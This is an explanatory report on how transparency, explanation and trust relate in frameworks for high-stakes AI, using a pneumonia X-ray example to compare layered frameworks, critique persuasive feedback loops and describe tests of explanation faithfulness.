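# How explainability, transparency and trust are connected in frameworks for high-stakes AI

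## What transparency, explanation and trust mean, and how they are meant to connect

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research aimed at giving people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. It exists because many successful systems are opaque. A neural network turns an input into an output through millions of numerical weights, and no single weight means anything to the person who has to act on the result. Researchers, regulators and standards bodies also hope that people who can see how a system works will understand it, and that people who understand it will trust it as much as it deserves. This hope matters most in medicine, lending and the control of vehicles and other machines, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone or lose them money.

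### A chest X-ray and the terms it needs

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department must decide whether to treat a patient who has a cough and a fever. The hospital's software analyzes the chest X-ray, reports an 85% probability of pneumonia, and overlays a heat map that marks a patch of the lower right lung in red.

Transparency is the availability of information about the system: its data, workings, performance, purpose and makers. The hospital may hold all of this in a file while the doctor sees none of it on her screen. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model turns inputs into outputs, and a neural network that reads images has very little of it. Explainability is a system's ability to give a person reasons for its outputs, whether or not the model is interpretable. The heat map is an attempt at this. It is a post-hoc explanation, because a separate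 method draws it after the network has computed the 85%. Its faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the network computed) can therefore differ from its plausibility (how convincing it seems to the doctor). A red patch over a cloudy area of lung can convince a doctor even if the score came from something else in the picture.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, its ability to do what a doctor relies on it to do. Trust is the doctor's attitude. She believes the system is trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to its errors. Reliance is acting on the system's output. She may rely on a system she does not trust because the ward's rules require it, or trust the system and still order a blood test. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) complain that the literature often confuses trust with trustworthiness. They cite a 2020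 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which described trustworthiness as the confidence that a model will act as intended. That confidence is the user's attitude, so a vendor who measures it does not learn whether the model will act as intended.

Perceived trustworthiness is the doctor's estimate of how good the system is, and it sits between the system's actual trustworthiness and her trust in it. She bases this estimate on trustworthiness cues, which are any information in or around the system that she uses to infer its quality, such as the percentage, the heat map, a regulator's label or a colleague's remark. Her trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Trust can match by luck, so theorists also speak of warranted trust, which the system's trustworthiness causes and which would change if the trustworthiness changed. Appropriate reliance means following the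 system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output.

Authors do not use the first three terms consistently. The American defence research agency DARPA, whose programme gave the field much of its vocabulary, uses "interpretable model" to mean a kind of model, such as a short list of rules. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) instead defines interpretability as the level to which a person gains, and can make use of, the information that explanations and transparency provide. A rule list is therefore interpretable in DARPA's sense whoever reads it, but in Tomsett and colleagues' sense it may be interpretable to an engineer and not to a patient. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) attributes the lack of consensus to the fact that several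 communities want different things when they ask a system "Why?".

### The assumed sequence

Most frameworks assume, openly or not, that disclosure leads by steps to a better outcome. Some divide the subject into finer levels and layers, but the chain below appears in much of the literature. The right-hand column shows how each step can fail in the X-ray case even if the other steps work.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
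|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The maker publishes how the model performs and on which patients | The published accuracy comes from adults, and the patient is a child |
| Explanation | The heat map marks the part of the image that drove the score | The map marks the lung, while the score depended on lettering at the edge of the film |
| Understanding | The doctor grasps what the map and the 85% mean | The map is faithful, but she takes a deeper red for a more severe infection |
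| Perceived trustworthiness | She estimates correctly how often the model is right | She understands this output well, but judges the model by its polished screen |
| Trust | She accepts vulnerability to the model's errors in proportion to that estimate | She rates the model above herself, yet will not accept the risk, because she answers for mistakes and the vendor does not |
| Reliance | She acts on the output when it is right | She trusts it rightly, but ward rules forbid treatment before a radiologist has reported |
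| Outcome | The patient recovers sooner | She treats a real pneumonia, and the patient reacts badly to the antibiotic |

Two failures can also cancel each other out. If the model is wrong about this patient and the doctor ignores it because she dislikes computers, the patient gets the right care and the hospital records a success. A hospital therefore cannot tell from outcomes alone which step went wrong. Asking doctors whether they like the heat maps will not settle it either. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) points out that people may say an explanation satisfies them when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

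A shorter version of the chain links explanation directly to trust. Visser and colleagues, following earlier work, call this the explainability-trust hypothesis. They object that it covers only half of what an explanation can do, because an explanation can expose a fault as well as indicate that an output is right. Suppose the heat map highlights the lettering at the edge of the film. The doctor disregards the 85%, and her trust falls. A study that measured only whether explanations raise trust would count this explanation as a failure, even though it did what she needed.

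*Contextual Trust* (2023) goes further and argues that explanation is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. It points out that soldiers trust a platoon leader, and children trust their teachers, without being told the reasons for an order. These examples show that trust can arise without explanation, but they leave open whether it is deserved, which is the question the longer chain is meant to address. A soldier who has seen the leader's record has evidence other than an explanation, and a doctor could similarly rely on a model's test results without looking at a heat map.

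### Four common forms of explanation

The most direct way to explain a model is to build one that a person can read. A decision tree is a series of questions that leads to an output, and a rule list is a column of conditions in which the first that applies determines the output. The first rule in a list for pneumonia might give a probability of 80% if oxygen saturation is below 92% and temperature is above 38.5 °C. A doctor can trace how the model reached its output for her patient, and the explanation is faithful because it is the model itself. But a tree with hundreds of branches is too long to read in practice, and rules need inputs that mean something to the reader, which the individual pixel brightnesses in an X-ray do not. Readable models may also be less accurate. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a tension in which deep learning is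 often the most accurate and least explainable method, while decision trees are often the least accurate and most explainable. They call their graph of this trade-off "notional", as it shows an expected pattern rather than measurements.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that case. It does not need access to the model's internal workings. SHAP, another widely used method, splits an output into a baseline φ₀ and one contribution per input, so that f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ. For example, a hypothetical model that uses patient records might give a patient a pneumonia score of 0.85, made up of a baseline of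 0.15, plus 0.40 for low oxygen, 0.25 for fever and 0.10 for a cough, minus 0.05 for the patient's youth. These figures describe the model's behaviour, but they do not establish that low oxygen causes pneumonia or that the model is right to give it so much weight.

Heat maps do the same for images, with pixels as the inputs. Some methods calculate how far the output would move if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a portion, which the software shows as colour. The map shows the doctor which areas influenced the output, but she has to work out what the network responded to there. A red patch on the lower right lung could mean the network responded to fluid, the edge of a rib or a wire lying on the patient's chest. Some maps can also mislead about which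 areas mattered, which is a failure of faithfulness.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the model to give another output. For an input x, the method looks for the nearest x′ at which the model's output crosses the decision threshold. Counterfactuals suit lending because they can show applicants what to change or dispute. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant with debts of €12,000 that it would have approved the loan had the debts been €8,000. But one refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and somebody must choose among them. It may be true that the model would have approved the same applicant at ten years younger, but this is useless to the applicant. For the X-ray, the counterfactual would be a second image, as close as possible to the first, on which the model no longer reports pneumonia, and the doctor could compare the two.

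### What is at stake, and for whom

Visser and colleagues name medical diagnosis, credit scoring, and parole and bail decisions as high-stakes uses. In each, an error does serious harm that is hard to undo and often falls on someone who did not choose the system. A film recommender meets none of these conditions. This distinction also matters to the theory of trust, because in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's (1995) account of trust between people, on which much work on AI draws, trust matters only when the person who trusts is vulnerable and runs some risk.

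Stakes also determine how far an explanation must shift a doctor's estimate to change her decision. If, for illustration, missing a pneumonia is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics to a patient who does not need them, she should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 10%. A heat map that lowers her estimate from 85% to 60% would not change her decision. A heat map that convinces her the software used only the lettering might, because she would go back to what she knew before seeing the software's result.

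She is also only one of the people with an interest in the explanation. Four audiences recur:

- the operator, who uses the system and often makes the decision (the doctor);
- the affected person, about whom someone decides (the patient, the loan applicant);
- the developer, who builds the system and wants to find its faults;
- the auditor, who checks it before use or investigates after harm.

Tomsett and colleagues identify six roles, separating the person who operates the system from the person who makes the decision, and including the people whose data trained it. Assigning these roles is not always simple. They debated who makes the decision in a medical consultation and listed both the doctor, who chooses among treatments on the system's advice, and the patient, who ultimately accepts or refuses. In a bank, senior staff set the rules for a decision, and the clerk who talks to the applicant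 only passes it on. The applicant's and lender's interests can also conflict, since the applicant wants to know how to get a better score and the lender fears that applicants who know will game the model. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarises the engineering standard IEEE P7001, which lists different groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An accident investigator needs records of what the system did, but an end user may want to ask "what would you do if ...?", which can't be answered from those records.

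### Where the idea came from

Research on explanation and research on trust both predate the present field. Researchers were already trying to make AI systems explainable in the 1970s. Gunning and Aha recount that early systems reasoned by logical inference, and a trace of the inference steps became the basis for explanation. Trust was a topic in automation research, where psychologists in the 1990s studied operators of automated machinery. Muir and Moray observed that people used automation if they trusted it and otherwise left it alone. Lee and Moray found that operators did not use it when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. In 2004 Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and later work on AI adopted this definition. Automation research also introduced the idea that trust can be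 too high as well as too low.

DARPA applied that idea to machine learning. In its August 2016 announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, it asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The agency had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm, or an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that the user would be an expert in the subject but not in AI, and that explanations need not be tailored to the user's expertise. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation. In the evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha describe, people would perform tasks with full, partial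 and no explanations, and with a conventional system for comparison. Evaluators would measure satisfaction, the user's mental model (her working picture of how the system behaves), task performance and appropriate trust.

That plan rested on a version of the sequence above, in which explanations improve the mental model, and a better mental model leads to better performance and appropriate trust. *Measures for explainable AI*, which reproduces an early diagram of the process, concedes that it is deficient as a psychological model but keeps it as a guide to what researchers should measure. Appropriate trust has remained an aim, though researchers no longer agree on how to achieve it. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) credits the 2016 announcement with bringing the term "appropriate trust" into common use, but argues that researchers should replace trust as a target with hypotheses that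 an experiment could refute. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still treats user trust as the field's main purpose, but argues that verification and certification by domain experts are a more reliable way to achieve it.

European policy started with requirements for the system. In April 2019, the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019). Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and must meet seven requirements, including transparency. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of transparency as traceability, or records of the data and processes behind an output; communication, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine; and explainability, which covers the human decisions around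 a system as well as its technical workings. Unlike DARPA, the group wanted explanations adapted to the person concerned. When a system has a significant impact, the people affected should receive an explanation "to the extent possible". When a model is too opaque to explain, other measures such as traceability and auditing must take the place of an explanation.

Schmude and colleagues conclude from this that transparency and explanation serve a different purpose. Transparency makes an explanation possible, and the explanation gives the affected person what she needs to contest the decision and seek redress. A patient whom the hospital wrongly sent home could use such an explanation in a complaint, even if she had never trusted the software.

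## The levels and layers that frameworks distinguish

Many frameworks divide transparency or explanation into levels or layers, but they divide different things. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) separates three things that an expert can know about a computer program. *Three Levels of AI Transparency* (Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz, 2023) separates the settings in which transparency matters: the algorithm, the user's interaction with it, and society. *A Multi-Layered Research Framework for Human-Centered AI* (De Silva, Halloluwa and Vyas, 2025) separates the stages of processing that an explanation passes through before it reaches a user. If a hospital claimed "level 2 transparency" for its X-ray software, the claim could mean that engineers understand the code, that doctors can question the system, or that the software simplifies its heat maps for beginners,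 depending on the framework.

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) also describes three levels, and at the last one a language model (the technology behind chatbots) writes explanations for the public. *C-XAI* (Naiseh, Simkute and colleagues, 2024) offers a design method aimed at calibrated trust. The table also includes the situation-awareness transparency model, developed for people who supervise autonomous machines. The MATCH model starts from the cues that users see instead of using levels.

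| Framework | What it divides | For whom | Where trust enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creel | Knowledge of a program: its algorithm, its code, and one run on particular hardware and data | Skilled makers and users | Outside the scheme, as one reason for wanting transparency |
| Haresamudram and colleagues | Settings: algorithm, interaction, society | Developers, users and the public | As the goal, which requires attention to every level |
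| Bello and colleagues | Steps in building an explanation: from the model and expert knowledge, through dialogue, to plain language | Developers, then domain experts, then end users and society | Throughout, and by name at the social level |
| De Silva and colleagues | Stages of processing: explainable base model, explanation fitted to the user, persuasion and feedback | Mainly the operator | As an expected result, which the persuasion layer actively pursues |
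| Naiseh and colleagues | No levels; it guides the design of an interface | Interface designers and the stakeholders they consult | As the design target, in the form of calibrated trust |
| Situation-awareness transparency model | What the operator learns: what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects next | Operators of autonomous machines | As an intended result, in the form of calibrated trust |

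Only some of these schemes are rankings. In Bello and colleagues' framework, each level uses what the previous one produced, so a system can reach a higher level. Creel's forms of transparency have no order, so a system with one form does not rank above a system with another.

### What an expert can know about a program

Creel writes about systems that even skilled people with full access can't understand. She sets aside cases where a company keeps its methods secret or the reader lacks the training to understand them. Her three forms of transparency follow from the three parts of a running program: an abstract method, the code that carries it out, and a machine that runs the code on particular data.

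Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. A program can lack it even when people wrote every line. For example, climate models grow as scientists add modules for clouds, oceans or sea ice, and programmers make the modules work together with "kludges", local fixes that have no basis in the science. After enough of these fixes, the general description of the model may no longer match what it does. A neural network lacks functional transparency from the start, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

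Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. Cosmologists knew what the packages should compute, but the comparison exposed coding errors they had not known about.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened during a particular run of a program, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. Data can cause similar problems. Some courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from the number of past arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased too, and a defendant's lawyer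 would need to know how the data came about to find the bias.

A person can have any one of these forms without the others. Creel disagrees on this point with the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who expected that breaking a program down into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm. An engineer could in principle trace every calculation that the X-ray network makes on one film. For a large enough program, the tracing would take longer than a lifetime, and even after finishing it the engineer would not know how the steps combine or how much each one contributed.

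Suppose the X-ray network raised its score because of lettering at the edge of the film, having learned to do so because a ward full of pneumonia patients used a scanner that printed those letters. The code and the learning algorithm both work as intended, so somebody has to look at the training films to find the cause. Creel describes a real case in which Google researchers wanted to know what an image-recognition network looked for when it identified dumbbells. They started from random noise and repeatedly altered it to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had rarely, if ever, shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, because it revealed something about the data.

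The classification is debatable because the pictures also showed which features the network used, which sounds like functional transparency, and the researchers had to infer from the pictures what the training set contained. Creel's three forms are easier to separate in conventional software than in a trained network, where the data largely determine the rules.

Still, Creel's scheme can be used to identify which kind of opacity a given tool reduces. LIME, for example, might show a doctor that a diagnosis of flu rested on sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel classes this as partial functional transparency. It gives the doctor the main factors in one decision, but not how the network computed the diagnosis, what hardware it ran on or how the data were collected. That may be enough for the doctor, since a full trace of the network would be useless to her. A developer could also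 use LIME to notice an absurd correlation, such as toe injuries predicting short-sightedness, but would need other tools to find its source. Creel concludes that people should seek the form of transparency that suits their task, and that one form can be enough, although removing as much opacity as possible requires all three.

Creel uses "transparency" differently from this report. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the word may refer either to a property of an AI system or to what a person can know. Creel's definitions use the second sense, since each begins with knowledge. If transparency is instead the availability of information, a vendor provides it by publishing its training films, but nobody knows about the lettering until somebody examines the films.

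Creel's paper treats trust mainly as a motive for transparency. She cites earlier work reporting that doctors avoid diagnostic tools that give no reasons, even when the tools have been shown to reduce error. An explanation might remedy this under-reliance. But a doctor could have any of the three forms of transparency and still misjudge how often the software is right, and Creel does not try to describe that judgement.

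### The algorithm, the user and society

All of Creel's forms concern the system itself. Haresamudram and colleagues treat the system as one of three levels, and complain that AI research often stops there. Their other two levels are interaction transparency, which brings in the user, and social transparency, which brings in society at large. They extend an argument from *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020), which distinguished algorithmic transparency from a wider "transparency in AI" and favoured the wider idea. Much the same group of researchers also wrote *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023), so the number three is not fixed.

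For the X-ray software, algorithmic transparency would let an engineer examine the network and the X-rays it was trained on. Interaction transparency would let the doctor find out, while using the software, what the 85% means and for which patients the figure is unreliable. Social transparency would let patients and the public learn that the hospital uses the software and who is responsible for its mistakes. A hospital could do well on only one of these, for example by giving engineers complete access while its doctors see only a percentage and its patients do not know that the software exists.

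Haresamudram and colleagues hold that all three levels must be considered if people are to trust AI. This is too strong as a claim about how trust arises, since patients routinely trust hospital equipment they know nothing about. It is more convincing as a claim about warranted trust. A patient's trust in the software can depend on how good the software is only if somebody can check the network, somebody notices when it fails in use, and the results reach people who can act on them. The patient need not do any of this herself. She can rely on an auditor who has examined the algorithm, provided she has some reason to think the auditor is competent and independent. On this reading, the levels describe a division of labour, and a failure at one level can leave trust at another without support.

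Bello and colleagues use a similar division to describe how to produce an explanation. At the first level, which is algorithmic and domain-based, methods such as SHAP or LIME extract the factors behind one output, and experts' knowledge supplies the right vocabulary. At the human-centred level, a person with some knowledge of the field questions the system, changes the inputs and sees how the output changes. At the social level, a language model explains the results in plain language to people without such knowledge and answers their follow-up questions.

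They illustrate the framework with loan approvals. In a simple version, SHAP might show that an applicant's debts lowered her score more than anything else. A loan officer then enters lower debts and sees whether the model would approve the loan. Finally, a language model explains the refusal to the applicant in writing, and she can ask why her salary did not make up for the debts. She could not get that answer from a static letter, so the conversation helps an applicant who does not know in advance what she will want to ask.

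The language model also adds a place where errors can enter. Bello and colleagues make the algorithmic level responsible for fidelity between the model and the explanation, but the language model writes its text after that level. Suppose that SHAP correctly reports a large negative contribution from debt, and the language model writes that paying off €4,000 will secure the loan. The attribution does not support that promise, because it describes how the scoring model arrived at this score, not what change would reverse the decision. A test of SHAP's accuracy would not catch the mistake. The bank would have to check the final letter against the scoring model, for instance by rerunning the application with the lower debt. Bello and colleagues call combining language models with other explanation methods a significant challenge.

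Bello and colleagues also adopt Biecek and Samek's division between two cultures of explanation. "RED" explanation helps developers explore data and debug models, while "BLUE" explanation serves users and deals with responsibility, law, trust and ethics. Bello and colleagues associate the algorithmic level with RED and the other two levels with BLUE. This describes current roles reasonably well, but if designers follow it strictly, finding faults becomes a job for developers and building trust a job for whoever designs the user's screen. Doctors need to find faults too, and an interface designed only to build trust might leave the lettering out of the heat map.

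### Three layers and a chest X-ray

De Silva and colleagues describe their framework as a pipeline and illustrate it with a pneumonia diagnosis much like the one used here. The base layer is an AI model with some form of explanation attached. For the model, they propose a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, trained on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. The network returns a probability, which is also 85% in their example.

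A method called Grad-CAM draws the heat map. Late in its processing, the network reduces the X-ray to a stack of small grids, each showing where a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the pneumonia score depends on each grid, multiplies the grid by that number, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. In symbols, the map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is grid k and αₖ is the average sensitivity of the score to it. In a common network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grids are only 7 by 7. The software stretches the result to fit the X-ray, so the smooth red patch the doctor sees shows only a rough location.

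The human-centred layer fits the explanation to the doctor's expertise and cognitive load, the mental effort it demands of her. She can click on part of the lung to ask about that region, and choose between a simple and a detailed account. The software also summarises its reasoning in words. In De Silva and colleagues' example, it reports that the model identified a hazy opacity in the lower left lung, of a kind common in bacterial pneumonia.

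That sentence contains more than the base layer can supply. Grad-CAM marks a location but does not identify haziness there, and a network trained only to detect whether pneumonia is present has no output for bacteria. Another component, perhaps a template or a language model that can describe typical pneumonia, would have to add those words. The doctor would then read a plausible description of a typical case and could easily mistake it for what the network found in her patient.

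The last layer, which De Silva and colleagues call "Persuasive Explanation & Feedback Loop", records whether the doctor accepts, modifies or rejects the output. The system uses these responses to adjust later explanations so that they remain "relevant, persuasive, and aligned with human cognitive processing", and if doctors often correct its diagnoses, it learns from the corrections. De Silva and colleagues expect that with all three layers, doctors will trust the system more and adopt it, explanations will demand a suitable amount of effort, and the system will keep improving.

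In the paper's healthcare section, De Silva and colleagues recommend a different base layer. They criticise SHAP and LIME because these post-hoc methods explain a decision only after the model has made it, and because clinicians find the results hard to interpret. They favour models that a person can read directly, in particular generalised additive models with pairwise interactions. Such a model adds up one curve for each factor, such as age or blood pressure, plus a few terms for pairs of factors, and a doctor can inspect every curve. But the worked example uses Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method of the type that the healthcare section advises against.

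Replacing the network with an additive model would change the task from finding pneumonia on an X-ray to estimating a patient's risk from her record. The additive models come from a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues on pneumonia risk and hospital readmission, which used patient records. These models draw curves for the named entries in a record, and an X-ray has no such entries. The choice of model affects every layer above it, because if the heat map misrepresents what the network computed, the human-centred layer will simplify a false account and the persuasion layer will make it more convincing.

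### Illustrations in place of an evaluation

According to the abstract, De Silva and colleagues' framework is "evaluated across healthcare, finance, and software development", but the paper reports no participants or measurements. The X-ray system is a design, and the cases in other fields mostly summarise existing work or describe what the framework should achieve. The software case, for example, is based on an earlier study, co-written by Halloluwa, that used SHAP to explain estimates of how much work a programming task would take. As De Silva and colleagues describe it, that study compared two kinds of model and did not involve adaptive explanations or a feedback loop. Another case has a heading about language models but repeats the paper's account of a dataset for grading mangoes.

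Elsewhere, the paper lists the effect of different explanation styles on users' trust as a research question, and its conclusion calls for deployments in real settings and large user studies. These passages are hard to reconcile with the statement that the framework ensures increased trust. The framework is better read as a proposal about what to build, with its effects on doctors still unknown.

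Frameworks of this sort can be built and tested with users, though De Silva and colleagues have yet to give users a working system. In *Trustworthy Transparency by Design*, Zieglmeier and Pretschner (2021) proposed software that monitors every use of a person's data, stores a verified record of it and shows that person the record. They built a version and studied it with a focus group over three months, in a setting modelled on a real case from an industry partner. Participants found the transparency beneficial and felt empowered by it. The study concerned the use of personal data, so it does not directly support explanations of diagnoses. Favourable reactions also do not establish that participants' trust matched how trustworthy the software was.

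### How persuasion can raise trust without raising accuracy

An explanation can change how often a doctor accepts the model's output without changing the output at all. Let p be the proportion of outputs that are right, r the proportion of right outputs that doctors accept, and w the proportion of wrong outputs that they accept. If the question is simply whether the patient has pneumonia, and a doctor who rejects the output decides the opposite, then

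- the acceptance rate is pr + (1 − p)w;
- the proportion of correct decisions is pr + (1 − p)(1 − w).

A higher w increases acceptance but reduces the number of correct decisions. A system that evaluates its explanations by acceptance will therefore rate them higher when doctors follow more of its mistakes.

In an invented example, a model is right for 80 of 100 patients. With a plain explanation, doctors accept 72 of the 80 right outputs and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With a more persuasive explanation, they accept 78 of the right outputs and 14 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 80 to 92, but the doctors decide correctly for 84 patients in both cases, because the six extra wrong outputs they accept cancel out the six extra right ones. The hospital might conclude from the increased use that its doctors had come to trust the software appropriately, although no more patients received the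 correct diagnosis. If the persuasive explanation had led doctors to accept 16 of the wrong outputs, the number of correct decisions would have fallen to 82.

A persuasive explanation can improve doctors' decisions when they would otherwise reject good advice out of habit, and Creel's remark about doctors who avoid useful tools suggests that this happens. But the persuasion layer, as De Silva and colleagues describe it, includes no way to distinguish doctors who were wrong to hesitate from those who were right.

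Learning from doctors' responses raises a further problem, because a doctor's acceptance is useful evidence about the patient only if she reached her own view. Suppose the network reports pneumonia because of the lettering, and the doctor accepts the result because the explanation is fluent and she is busy. If the system records her acceptance as confirmation, it will treat the film as another example of pneumonia with lettering at the edge. The network would then in effect be learning from its own output, and later training could strengthen the error.

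Corrections are more informative, since a doctor who overrules the system has usually noticed something. De Silva and colleagues emphasise corrections, but the more persuasive the system's explanations are, the fewer of its mistakes doctors will correct. Doctors can also overrule an output that was right, in which case the system learns their error. A hospital could avoid much of this by training the system on evidence that does not depend on the doctor's reaction to its output, such as a later scan, a laboratory result or the judgement of a radiologist who has not seen that output.

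A system that keeps learning also changes after people have tested it. The doctor's estimate of its reliability may be accurate in January but wrong by June. Her trust would then be out of date, even though she had not been careless.

### The case for adapting explanations

These objections apply to persuasion, but there is still a good argument for the human-centred layer. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, a review of how researchers present explanations to users, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) point out that there is no typical user and that one person's requirements can change over time. A junior doctor seeing her first cases may need to know why cloudiness in the lung suggests pneumonia. A radiologist already knows that and may want only a warning that the film resembles few of those in the training set. Showing both the same screen will waste the radiologist's time or confuse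 the junior doctor, and neither will be well placed to notice an error.

Longer explanations do not solve this. Zieglmeier and Pretschner cite studies in which excessive or badly framed transparency reduced users' trust, and others in which overly technical explanations did not help. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews research on experts who work with AI and finds that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. Simkute proposes fitting the interface to the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time pressure. An emergency doctor with two minutes and a consultant planning a week of treatment could then receive different explanations of the same output. Simkute developed concrete suggestions in workshops with interface designers and worked through imagined scenarios in journalism, so this framework too is a design proposal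 whose effect on experts' decisions has yet to be measured.

The case for adapting explanations depends on what the system adapts to. Simpler words, a different order or a shorter text can help a doctor understand the same facts, but choosing the version she is most likely to agree with aims at agreement instead. The two can look alike because a doctor who understands a correct output will usually accept it. Designers could tell them apart by testing explanations on past cases with known diagnoses, including some the model got wrong. A version that helps doctors accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones is worth keeping, even if overall acceptance falls.

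Adapting explanations to the user also creates problems that a fixed explanation avoids. The software has to estimate the user's expertise and may get it wrong, and a simple mode may omit the warning a beginner needs most. Two doctors discussing a patient may have seen different explanations of the same result. An accident investigator would also need a record of which version the doctor saw.

C-XAI addresses purpose before anyone builds the interface. Naiseh and colleagues treat over-trust and under-trust as errors that designers can reduce, and they give designers templates and guidance for working with stakeholders. The method comes from Naiseh (2021), a doctoral thesis also titled *C-XAI*, which first identified how existing explanation interfaces fail to support calibration. A study of clinical decision support tools suggests why designers need to consider both errors. *How the different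 explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) compared four classes of explanation. Users found two of them easier to understand, but the researchers warn that any kind of explanation can introduce over-reliance.

Unlike De Silva and colleagues, C-XAI's developers evaluated their framework, in two stages. They report that it has the potential to help designers build interfaces with calibration in mind. But designers can do so and still produce a screen that misleads doctors. To find out whether C-XAI achieves its purpose, researchers would have to give doctors interfaces designed with and without it and compare how often they follow the model, including in cases where the model is wrong.

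## Whether an explanation is true to the model

An interface that suits a doctor can still mislead her if its explanation misrepresents how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

How plausible an explanation seems to a doctor depends on what she expects, so it can differ from how faithful the explanation is to the model's computation, which she cannot see. For example, developers can train a separate text generator on explanations that people have written. The generator learns to produce what people would say about a case, which may have nothing to do with what the model did.

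Suppose again that the score came from the lettering, but the heat map marks the lung. The doctor reads the map as its designers intended and concludes that the software detected cloudiness. She so expects it to work equally well on films from another scanner, trusts it more, and accepts its next output, which is wrong. Her inferences were reasonable, but the map was wrong, so teaching her to read heat maps more carefully would not help. She needs evidence that does not depend on the map, such as the software's record on her own hospital's films.

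A faithful map would have marked the lettering and looked absurd. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, treat an explanation that is faithful but implausible as evidence of a problem with the model. Yet they also hold that an explanation must be plausible to be understood, and therefore to be useful. The faithful map is a counterexample, since the doctor would understand it at once. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to plausibility as a goal and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

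### Changing what the explanation points to

Researchers test whether a heat map is faithful by altering parts of the input, because they have no list of what determined the network's output to compare with the map. If the map is faithful, altering the marked area should change the score much more than altering an unmarked area of the same size.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes such a test on chest X-rays. Heat maps had highlighted text markers. The researchers took pairs of X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without, swapped the markers and measured how the model's output changed. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Almost any alteration changes the output slightly, so a marker counts as important only if swapping it has more effect than swapping a random patch.

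Other tests work through the whole image. A deletion test blurs or blanks out pixels, starting with those the map marks most strongly, and records the model's probability as it goes. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall steeply. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the map is faithful, the probability should rise quickly.

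For numerical explanations, Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out. The explanation gives each input a weight, and φ is the list of weights. If a researcher subtracts an amount I from the input x, the explanation predicts that the score s will fall by φᵀI, which is each weight times the change in its input, added up. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual fall:

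E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Suppose an explanation gives temperature a weight of 0.05 per degree. Lowering the temperature in a patient's record by 2 degrees should then lower her score by 0.10. If the score falls by 0.30, the gap is 0.20 and its square is 0.04. The researcher repeats this with many changes and averages the squared gaps. A lower average means a more faithful explanation.

All these tests can be misled by altered inputs that look unlike the training data. If a grey square covers one lung in an X-ray, the score may change because of the square itself rather than because the lung is hidden. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, describes how Hooker and colleagues tried to measure the effect of removing features by retraining the model on images without the highlighted ones. Several explanation methods did little better than a random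 ranking. But retraining produces a different model from the one being explained.

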